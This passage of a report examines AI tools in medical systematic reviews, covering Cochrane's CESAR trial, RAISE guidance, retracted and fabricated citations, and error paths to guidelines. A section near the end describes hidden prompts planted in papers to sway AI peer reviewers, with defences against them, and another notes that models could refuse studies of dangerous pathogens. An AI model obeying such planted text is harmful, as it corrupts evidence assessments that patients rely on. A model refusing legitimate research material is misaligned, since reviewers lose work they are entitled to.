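In that study, people alone reached 86.5% sensitivity and people with Claude reached 89.4%, so both would have missed the 90% limit in any case. Unless CESAR measures sensitivity differently, it could drop a tool that extracts data better than people do. The limits reflect what users hope for, so readers will also need to see how each tool compares with the human control.

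CESAR sets no minimum specificity for abstract screening, so a tool could pass by keeping most of the records. In one test on a list published by Nested Knowledge, the maker of a tool in the trial, one way of using its software had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.21. Another had a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.46. The first would pass CESAR's sensitivity rule but leave people with most of the reading, and the second would fail. However, CESAR records the share of records kept, which should show when a tool keeps too many.

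### Choosing Laser AI and Nested Knowledge

Tool developers sent Cochrane 48 proposals in late 2025. Cochrane staff kept 18 whose tools were affordable and already available, had undergone some evaluation, and covered screening or data extraction. They then scored these proposals on four criteria, giving double weight to the quality of the evaluations and to alignment with RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible use. The nine highest-scoring proposals went to seven volunteers from an AI methods group that Cochrane runs with three other organisations. The volunteers removed two tools without public evaluation studies and independently ranked the rest, and Cochrane selected the top two. Cochrane says the other five are in reserve.

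The order did not simply follow the RAISE scores. Nested Knowledge scored highest, with 8 out of 10. Laser AI scored 6, below four other tools on the shortlist, including otto-SR and Elicit with 7 each. Cochrane preferred tools that handle both screening and data extraction, so that review authors wouldn't have to learn several programs. It had also hoped to favour open-source software, but only one open-source tool reached the final seven, and it could not extract data.

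Cochrane excluded tools that run several tasks in a row without human oversight, so the results will provide little evidence about fully autonomous pipelines. It also gave lower priority to some tools that require users to write their own prompts. The staff and volunteers chose tools using only information from the developers, so selection is weak evidence that a tool works. Cochrane stresses that selection is not an endorsement. It paid each developer a small contribution so that it could bind them by contract on matters such as data protection.

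Gartlehner declared an institutional conflict of interest but reported no personal relationship with either company. Gartlehner is affiliated with RTI International, a research institute that partners with Nested Knowledge and made an equity investment in it in 2024. Gartlehner also co-convenes the AI methods group whose volunteers ranked the tools. The team published its stopping rules in advance, which leaves less room for favouritism, but someone still has to judge which errors are major. Hiding the source of each answer from the graders, as Gartlehner's earlier study did, would be a good safeguard.

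Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026. In September it still expected findings "later in the year" (Cochrane, 2026), and no results appear to have come out by early December.

### RAISE and the joint position statement

RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) began with a survey that drew 164 responses, and its first version was posted in September 2024. It now consists of three papers, on recommendations for practice, on building and evaluating tools, and on selecting and using them. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair describe separate duties for review authors, methodologists, organisations and developers.

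Before adopting a tool, a review team should work through five topics: its purpose, the origin of its training and test data, whether it performs well enough, whether the team can use it properly, and its transparency and licences. The team can then proceed, proceed with extra safeguards, or decide against the tool. RAISE also sorts uses of AI into five categories:

| Category | What the review team should do |
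|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, while allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Check the output carefully, which typically means reading all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | First show that the tool performs well enough on this review |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat the output as a starting point, or as an addition to the usual method |
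| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on the output |

The categories apply to tasks as well as tools. In the February 2026 tables, search agents such as Undermind are acceptable for exploring the literature but should not be part of the formal search. Drafting a protocol with a chatbot requires verification. Uses that require validation include screening, data extraction and assessing study quality.

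Verification and validation require very different amounts of work. Verification means checking the model's output. For validation, a team compares the model with people on part of the review and can then use the rest of its output if the performance is adequate. RAISE seems to allow a model to screen some records alone. The rapid reviews statement by Gartlehner and colleagues is stricter. It calls for a human reviewer to verify all AI output and does not allow full automation of any step. Validation provides weak evidence when the review has few eligible studies.

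In November 2025, four organisations that publish reviews endorsed the aims of RAISE. They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes review authors responsible for the content and for the decision to use AI. They may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and they must keep people involved.

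Authors have to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This includes deciding whether a study is eligible, extracting data, rating risk of bias or certainty, pooling results and drafting conclusions or plain-language summaries. They generally needn't declare help with spelling or grammar. The declaration should give:

- the tool's name and version, and the dates of use
- its purpose and the steps it affected
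- the justification, with evidence that the tool is sound and suits this particular review
- the authors' financial and other interests in the tool, and its funding
- its limitations and their possible effect on the review

Authors should plan all this in the protocol, using the template in the statement. Where practical, they should also share their prompts, outputs and code. The version and date matter because a test of one model is weak evidence about its successor. A living review may need a new validation whenever the vendor changes the model.

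The statement sets no minimum sensitivity and does not define how much oversight is enough. Flemyng and colleagues ask review authors to consider who will use the review and how much error those readers can tolerate. This is sensible because reviews differ so much, but two teams could make opposite decisions about the same tool and both comply with the statement.

The same people did much of this work. Nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE, and several belong to the CESAR team. Thomas, RAISE's lead author, also declares leading the development of the review software EPPI-Reviewer. Their experience is an advantage, but the statement's support for RAISE is not independent.

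### What health agencies accept

NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, says in *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* (last reviewed in August 2024) that companies and other organisations submitting evidence should use AI only when it has demonstrable value, explain why they chose it and discuss their plans with NICE. It sees possible uses in writing search strategies, classifying studies and screening. The NHS's *NICE Joint Information Day 2025* (2025) includes the principle that AI should augment human involvement rather than replace it. NICE says it has since studied generative AI in more detail and intends to add early good-practice principles to its position.

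Other agencies have concentrated on screening. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* reports that Germany's IQWiG accepts that validated classifiers may assist with screening titles and abstracts, while the European network EUnetHTA mentions review platforms but makes no recommendations specific to AI. The review found no formal recommendations on using AI for data extraction or risk-of-bias assessment in the methods guidance of IQWiG, NICE or EUnetHTA. A company that wants to use a model for these steps therefore has little guidance beyond general principles.

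The US National Academies are updating their standards for systematic reviews. In April 2026 their committee heard from Thomas and Hair about RAISE, and from Gartlehner and the makers of both CESAR tools in the webinar series *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). Thomas and Hair proposed that the new standards adopt the position statement's four expectations: responsibility, justification, reporting and oversight.

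### Wide use, weak evaluations

In a 2022 survey, 89% of respondents had tried an automation tool. According to Tahmasebi and colleagues, they used such tools most often for screening, and most reported saving time. These were users' own impressions from before ChatGPT was released. Published reviews that disclose their use of AI should give a better picture in future, as Cochrane has added a heading for this disclosure to all its reviews.

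Some teams already let software make some screening decisions. The HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon, which maintains living reviews on topics such as anxiety and the four-day school week, screens studies with DistillerSR, using thresholds for the program's confidence score. The institute reports that the program wrongly excluded virtually no potentially eligible studies and wrongly kept less than 0.5%. Partial automation can therefore work in practice, but the same thresholds may not suit a review with different criteria.

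Review authors looking for published evidence to justify a tool will find many studies, but few that match their own use of it. A living map of research on AI in reviews contained more than 1,000 studies by May 2026. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis* (2026), Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt describe this research as highly fragmented, with studies testing different models, versions and review steps, often on small samples. Harasgama and colleagues (2026) report a lack of studies that compare types of AI on the same step or test them under practical conditions.

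The position statement requires authors to justify using a tool, but published tests rarely cover the same tool, version and kind of review. Authors can instead test the tool within their own review, but this takes time and skill, and a small team may put more work into the test than the tool saves. Cochrane and other large organisations could reduce this work by testing tools centrally and repeating the tests when versions change.

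### The case for more and for less human control

People who want strict human control point to the errors AI tools make. Gartlehner and colleagues cite a review in which AI tools made wrong screening decisions in 0% to 29% of cases (median 10%) and extracted data incorrectly in 4% to 31% (median 14%). A tool's accuracy in one review is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the next. A model also can't be held accountable for its mistakes, so a person has to understand the work well enough to defend it. Gartlehner and colleagues think fully autonomous reviews are a long way off, though systems such as otto-SR already automate several steps.

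The case for looser control starts from human error. In Gartlehner's studies, single volunteer screeners missed 13% of eligible studies, and people working without AI got 11% of data elements wrong. If a model is at least as accurate on a task, requiring a person to check everything may add cost without improving the review much, particularly if the checker tends to defer to the model. Slow reviews also do harm, because doctors may rely on outdated evidence while they wait.

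Both sides can cite real error rates, so the disagreement is about how many of a model's errors a human checker would remove and how much work that would take, which studies seldom measure. Until they do, it seems reasonable to be strictest where a mistake is hard to discover later. An independent human reader or a cautious cut-off is worth the extra work when a model rejects records, while a sample audit is probably enough for details that affect neither the pooled result nor its certainty.

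Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues also suggest that agents could ask people for guidance when unsure. This could use reviewers' time better than having them read everything, as long as the agents are unsure about the cases they are likely to get wrong. Researchers could test ReviewPilot, PARIS and similar systems for this by counting the errors in the cases the systems did not refer to a person.

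## How errors can reach guidelines and patients

An error in a review causes harm only when someone acts on it. Several people could usually catch it before then, but most see only a summary of the review and assume someone earlier checked the details.

### From a review to a patient

A guideline panel often starts from the review's summary of findings, which gives the pooled effect and the GRADE certainty for each outcome. The panel weighs benefits against harms, costs and patients' preferences, and then recommends for or against the treatment. An insurer or health service may use the same pooled effect to estimate how much it would pay for each patient helped. The makers of clinical decision tools condense the guideline or review into a few sentences, and a doctor may read only those during an appointment. Some tools, such as OpenEvidence, use a language model to write these sentences.

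| Point on the path | Who could catch an error | What they would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Finished review | Co-authors, peer reviewers, journal editors | The search, the exclusions and the trial reports behind the main result |
| Guideline | The panel's methodologists and disease specialists | The trials with the most weight, and any well-known trial that is missing |
| Funding decision | The funder's analysts, and companies or patient groups with a stake in the outcome | The effect size and baseline risk in the cost calculation |
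| Clinical decision tool | The tool's medical editors | The source, date and certainty of each sentence |
| Treatment | The doctor, the pharmacist and the patient | Whether the advice suits this patient, and what happens afterwards |

Errors become harder to catch as a review's findings pass into guidelines and then to patients, because less of the original data is visible at each step. A specialist on a guideline panel may notice that a large trial is missing, but a doctor who reads that a drug "reduces pain" can't tell that someone entered a standard error as a standard deviation. Patients are in the worst position to notice an error. If a treatment doesn't help them, they can't conclude that the review was wrong, because a treatment that works on average still fails some people.

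### When an error changes a recommendation

An error changes a recommendation when it moves the result across a threshold the panel uses. Suppose a panel will strongly recommend the painkiller from the pooling example only if the whole 95% interval shows a reduction of at least one point. The correct interval runs from −2.19 to −0.51, so the drug doesn't qualify. Entering trial C's standard error as a standard deviation changes the interval to −3.10 to −2.54, and the drug then qualifies. By contrast, switching to a random-effects analysis of the correct data barely moves the estimate and leaves the recommendation unchanged.

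The same error can change one user's decision and not another's. Suppose compression stockings cost $20 a pair and an insurer will pay up to $3,000 to prevent one symptomless clot. With a risk ratio of 0.10 and a baseline risk of 10 clots per 1,000 passengers, stockings prevent 9 clots for $20,000, or about $2,200 each. If someone miscopied the risk ratio as 0.40, stockings would seem to prevent only 6 clots, at about $3,300 each. A guideline panel might recommend stockings with either risk ratio, but the insurer would refuse to pay for them if it relied on the wrong one.

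Errors in a review are much easier to document than harm to patients. Researchers can find an error by looking up a reference or rerunning a meta-analysis. To show that the error harmed patients, they would have to show that it changed a recommendation, that doctors followed the recommendation, and that patients did worse as a result. The evidence on AI errors in reviews is far from showing this.

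### Retracted trials that reached guidelines

The best-documented route from bad data to guidelines doesn't depend on AI. Journals retract a trial when they no longer stand behind it, often because its data are unreliable or invented. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and followed their citations. They found that 312 of the trials had entered meta-analyses, in 847 systematic reviews. The team then removed the retracted trials from 3,902 of these meta-analyses and pooled the rest again:

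| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |

Meta-analyses with few trials were the most likely to change. The most seriously affected results came from 68 reviews, and the team found 157 guideline documents that had drawn on those reviews. Four of their examples show how differently such an error can end:

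| Comparison and outcome | With retracted trials | Without them | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droperidol or granisetron, nausea after surgery | Risk ratio 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), 19 trials | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), 3 trials | The panel did not use this result |
| Droperidol or placebo, dizziness | Risk ratio 1.01 (0.40 to 2.54), 8 trials | No trials left | The panel called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established" |
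| Letrozole or clomiphene, number of dominant follicles | Mean difference −0.40 (−1.68 to 0.89), 4 trials | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23), 3 trials | The panel advised against letrozole's drug class alone for unexplained infertility |
| ACE inhibitors or placebo, walking distance | Mean difference 126 (−95 to 346), 4 trials | −47 (−71 to −24), 2 trials | None found |

The infertility guideline is the closest to a case where an error changed a recommendation. Its panel saw no benefit over clomiphene, but including one retracted trial had hidden a small but consistent difference in the number of follicles. The corrected result doesn't show that the advice was wrong, because the outcome couples want is a baby. The statement on anti-nausea drugs also rested on far more data than the eight trials of dizziness.

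The figure of 157 therefore measures exposure to bad evidence, not the number of wrong recommendations. A reader response in the *BMJ*, *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, also notes that some outcomes matter far more to patients than others. Xu's team appear to have counted a meta-analysis as seriously affected when all its trials had been retracted. There were 205 such meta-analyses and 218 seriously affected results in total, so most of those results probably lost all their evidence rather than changed direction.

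Of the 847 reviews, 38% were published after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials, so checking for retractions before publication would have helped those review teams. The other 62% would have needed a second check after publication. Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after the trial was published, and a quarter came more than seven years after.

A language model can't check from memory whether a trial has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classed 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong. False alarms were rare, with 55 in a test on 34,070 sound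 articles, so the models mostly treat articles as valid by default. Ordinary software can do the check instead, by looking up every included trial in a database of retractions just before pooling and at intervals afterwards.

Fabricated trials that nobody has retracted are harder to deal with. A forger can describe perfect randomisation and complete follow-up, so a model that assesses risk of bias from the article alone may rate the trial as low risk. Reviewers can look for a registry entry, check whether the reported numbers are possible and ask for the raw data. Only 19% of the retracted trials in Xu's study were registered, but many genuine older trials were also unregistered.

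Organised fraud makes this a bigger task. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a scheme that sells authorship. Guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cite these papers, but a citation doesn't show whether a recommendation depended on the paper.

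### Invented references in official health documents

Invented evidence can also enter policy without passing through a systematic review. A White House report on children's health, published in May 2025, cited studies that did not exist, including one for its figures on the overprescription of asthma drugs. According to PolitiFact, the supposed first author of that study, Harold Farber, called the claim an "overgeneralization" of Farber's actual research. The revised report omits the figures and says only that there is evidence that oral steroids are overprescribed for mild asthma.

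According to a *New York Times* article in the AI Incident Database, a spokeswoman for the US health department called the faults "minor citation and formatting errors" and did not answer a question about their source. That description doesn't fit the asthma figures, because correcting a formatting error wouldn't have required removing them. However, nobody has confirmed that AI wrote the references, and the revised claim may well be true.

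In a second American case, the health department wrote new rules in 2026 for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The rules required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. The department's funding notices cited seven articles, but someone who checked them for a lawsuit could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals.

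In August a federal judge blocked the rules. The judge saw signs of AI in the references, but this was only one of many problems, including vague terms and requirements with little evidence behind them. Education Week (2026) reports that the judge did not reinstate grants the department had already cancelled, which Common Dreams values at about $67 million. The department had cancelled those grants because of its new priorities, so their loss is not a documented effect of the false references, though the references did make a policy choice look better supported than it was.

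Consultants can introduce the same problem. Deloitte gave the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador a 526-page health report that contained false citations, and later reissued it with corrections, according to Scroll.in. Outside health, South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy in which at least 6 of 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*.

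In most of these cases, journalists or opponents in court found the errors after publication. A non-expert could have identified the invented articles beforehand by searching for them online.

### How invented references get past authors and editors

Tay explains that a chatbot that doesn't look anything up assembles references from patterns in its training data, so a reference can combine real researchers, a real journal and a plausible date. Asking for more citations may make this worse. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, though looser prompts more often led to unsupported statements.

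Using a language model is risky even for clerical work such as formatting references, which ordinary reference software does without inventing anything. Two authors had Microsoft Copilot turn a list of PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and did not check the output. *PNAS* retracted their commentary in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be traced (李 and 梅, 2026, *谁的锅？*).

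Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, searched 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for fabricated references. Their program compared each reference with the database entry for its PubMed number, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out formatting differences. The program then searched for the remaining titles in four databases and counted a reference as fabricated if it found no match. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

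The audit flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, about one in 24,000. Some are false alarms, since human reviewers confirmed only 91% of a sample. But the true number is probably higher, because the program skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed number, and an invented article often won't have one. Practical Neurology notes that the audit can't show how many came from AI rather than paper mills or deliberate fraud. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged remain uncorrected.

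CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, 57% more than the 10.6 per 10,000 in other papers. "Review articles" here can include essays that summarise a field without a systematic method. In a systematic review, a reviewer has to obtain the full text before extracting any data, and should discover then if a trial is invented. The larger danger is in background sections, policy reports and guideline introductions, where a reference can support a claim without anyone opening it. Topaz argues that fabricated references affect patients directly through guidelines. This is plausible, but the audit did not trace any of them to a treatment decision.

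Careful authors can miss an invented reference too. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview in Chinese, Topaz said the idea for the audit came from an invented reference that a chatbot had added to Topaz's own manuscript. It got past several rounds of checking before a journal editor questioned it.

Before peer review, software can check whether a manuscript's references exist, but checking whether they support its claims is harder. Letting a model search the web helps only partly. In a benchmark that included questions on medical guidelines, Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced, gave false or unsupported information in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

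### Spin and claims that are too broad

Spin is wording that makes a result look better than the data justify. If a trial measures 12 independent outcomes and the treatment does nothing, the chance that at least one outcome reaches statistical significance at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The authors can then build the abstract around that outcome and mention the main outcome, which was not significant, only in passing. A model given only the abstract may repeat their emphasis.

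Claims can also grow broader with each retelling. A trial in men aged 40 to 60 might find that a drug "may reduce" pain over 12 weeks. The review's summary might refer to "adults" instead, the guideline might leave out the 12 weeks, and a leaflet might drop the "may". A person or a model could make any of these small changes.

Models were prone to this in Gumus's test, but nobody knows how such errors affect patients.

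Reviewers can reduce spin by ignoring authors' conclusions and extracting the main outcome listed in the trial's registry entry. Software can also compare the wording of a conclusion with its GRADE rating, which would catch many of the overstatements in Gumus's test.

### One mistake in many reviews

Suppose that 20 reviews include the same trial, and that anyone extracting its data has a 10% chance of misreading the main result. If 20 teams work separately, about two will get it wrong, and a guideline panel that compares the reviews will notice the discrepancy. If all 20 use one model that reads the trial the same way each time, there is a 10% chance that every review is wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but if the model misreads the trial, the panel would see no discrepancy and would mistake the agreement for strong confirmation.

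Real models vary somewhat between runs, so the effect would be less extreme. But models from different companies tend to make similar screening decisions, so using several gives only partial protection. If a popular model refuses to process studies of dangerous pathogens, the same trials could also disappear from many reviews. Human teams share errors too, for example when they copy data from an earlier review.

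No case of this kind is known in medical guidelines, but this is weak reassurance because the error is hard to notice. The best defence is for a person to independently extract the few numbers that most affect the main result. Teams should also publish their data tables and the model's name and version, so that if someone later discovers that a model misreads a certain kind of table, other teams can find and correct the affected reviews.

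An automated review can also become a source for the next one. When an agent finds an existing review, it tends to repeat the findings, as in Gumus's test. If that review contained an error, the agent's answer would seem to confirm it. The review may also enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat the error without searching. This harm is plausible but not documented, though human reviewers already behave similarly. Xu and colleagues found that researchers kept citing reviews that contained retracted trials, and that most of those reviews remained uncorrected. A panel can protect itself by tracing each conclusion to the underlying trials and counting each trial only once, however many reviews include it.

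### Text planted to sway a model

Someone who expects a model to assess a paper can add text meant to influence the assessment. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that prompts aimed at AI peer reviewers have ended up in published papers. Such text could in principle affect whether a model includes a trial or how it rates the trial's risk of bias. The documented cases concern peer review, so harm to a medical review remains hypothetical.

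A system should treat everything in a paper as material to assess and never as an instruction. Software can flag text that addresses a model or that a human reader can't see on the page. It also helps if a person rates the most influential trials without seeing the model's answer.

### A review in two days

Automation makes it easier to produce weak reviews as well as good ones. Salehi-Pourmehr, Kabiri and Hajebrahimi, who teach review methods in Iran, describe an example in *When AI Meets Systematic Reviews* (2026). A doctoral student used an AI tool to review research on AI in emergency stroke imaging. The review included 59 studies and took about two days. The manuscript was well organised, and its summary-of-findings table looked professional.

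The supervisor found the problems only by checking the work behind it. The search did not fit the question well, so an experienced librarian had to design a new one. The extracted data were incomplete, especially where the information was in the full text rather than the abstract. The student had also started rating the certainty of the evidence without doing the groundwork.

This is one anecdote, and the supervisor caught the problems, but it illustrates why a large number of such reviews would be hard to handle. A peer reviewer who reads only the manuscript would see the polished tables, and finding the weaknesses took a specialist and a new search. A system such as LUMEN can draft another review cheaply within hours. A panel with ten conflicting reviews might also pick the one it likes.

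Journals can ask for a protocol registered in advance, the full search strategy and the extracted data, then check the data from a few trials against the trial reports. Guideline panels can rate the review with AMSTAR 2. Peer reviewers and panels could use models for some of this checking, although a model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the review.

### The harm done by slow and missing reviews

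Patients can also be harmed when a review is late, out of date or missing. The classic example is corticosteroids for women about to give birth prematurely. The first trial to show that the treatment helps premature babies survive was published in 1972, and more trials followed, but nobody published a systematic review of them until 1989. Cochrane believes that tens of thousands of babies probably suffered or died unnecessarily because most obstetricians didn't know how well the treatment worked. That number is a rough estimate, but the harm is better established than any harm from an automated review.

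A faster review that may contain errors can save more lives than a slower, faultless one if its errors are corrected soon enough. Suppose a treatment prevents one death per 1,000 patients, and 100,000 patients a year could receive it. Waiting a year for a faultless review would then result in 100 preventable deaths. A review that is available immediately but has a 5% chance of missing the benefit for five years would result in 25 on average (0.05 × 5 × 100). If the mistake lasted 20 years, the average would be 100, and the faster review would have no advantage.

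The time it takes to correct a mistake therefore matters as much as the error rate, and most of the reviews in Xu's study went uncorrected. The calculation also assumes that doctors act on the review at once, and it leaves out the opposite error of recommending a harmful treatment. Many reviews confirm existing practice, so finishing them faster does little for the patients concerned.

Automation seems most valuable for questions with no current review and for updates after an important new trial. If the alternative is an outdated review, a faster one with a few known weaknesses may be safer, provided that it lists them and someone remains responsible for correcting it. This doesn't justify skipping checks that take a few hours, such as looking up retractions or rereading the most heavily weighted trials.

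### What agencies and journals require

Besides NICE and the four organisations behind the joint position statement, others have begun to set conditions for AI-assisted evidence:

| Organisation | What it requires or asks |
|---|---|
| Canada's Drug Agency | Use AI transparently and rigorously, and only where it is appropriate and valuable |
| *PNAS* | Verify all AI-generated content, and don't use AI to make images unless the software is the subject of the research |
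| *Science* journals | The publisher checks references with automated tools |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Bidders for government contracts disclose all intended uses of AI, and the province may assess the risks |

李 and 梅 describe the rules for *PNAS* and *Science*. Scroll.in reports that the province added its rule after the Deloitte report. Specialists in health economics have published a reporting checklist, ELEVATE-GenAI, whose ten topics include accuracy and reproducibility. Another proposed checklist, PRISMA-trAIce, extends PRISMA to reviews that used AI.

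Most of these rules concern disclosure and responsibility. Disclosure helps a guideline panel know where to look for errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong number, and authors can't declare an error they never noticed. Automated reference checks catch one kind of error before publication, and Topaz and colleagues want every publisher to run them before peer review. None of the rules in the table sets a maximum error rate or requires a review team to recheck its trials for retractions after the review is published.
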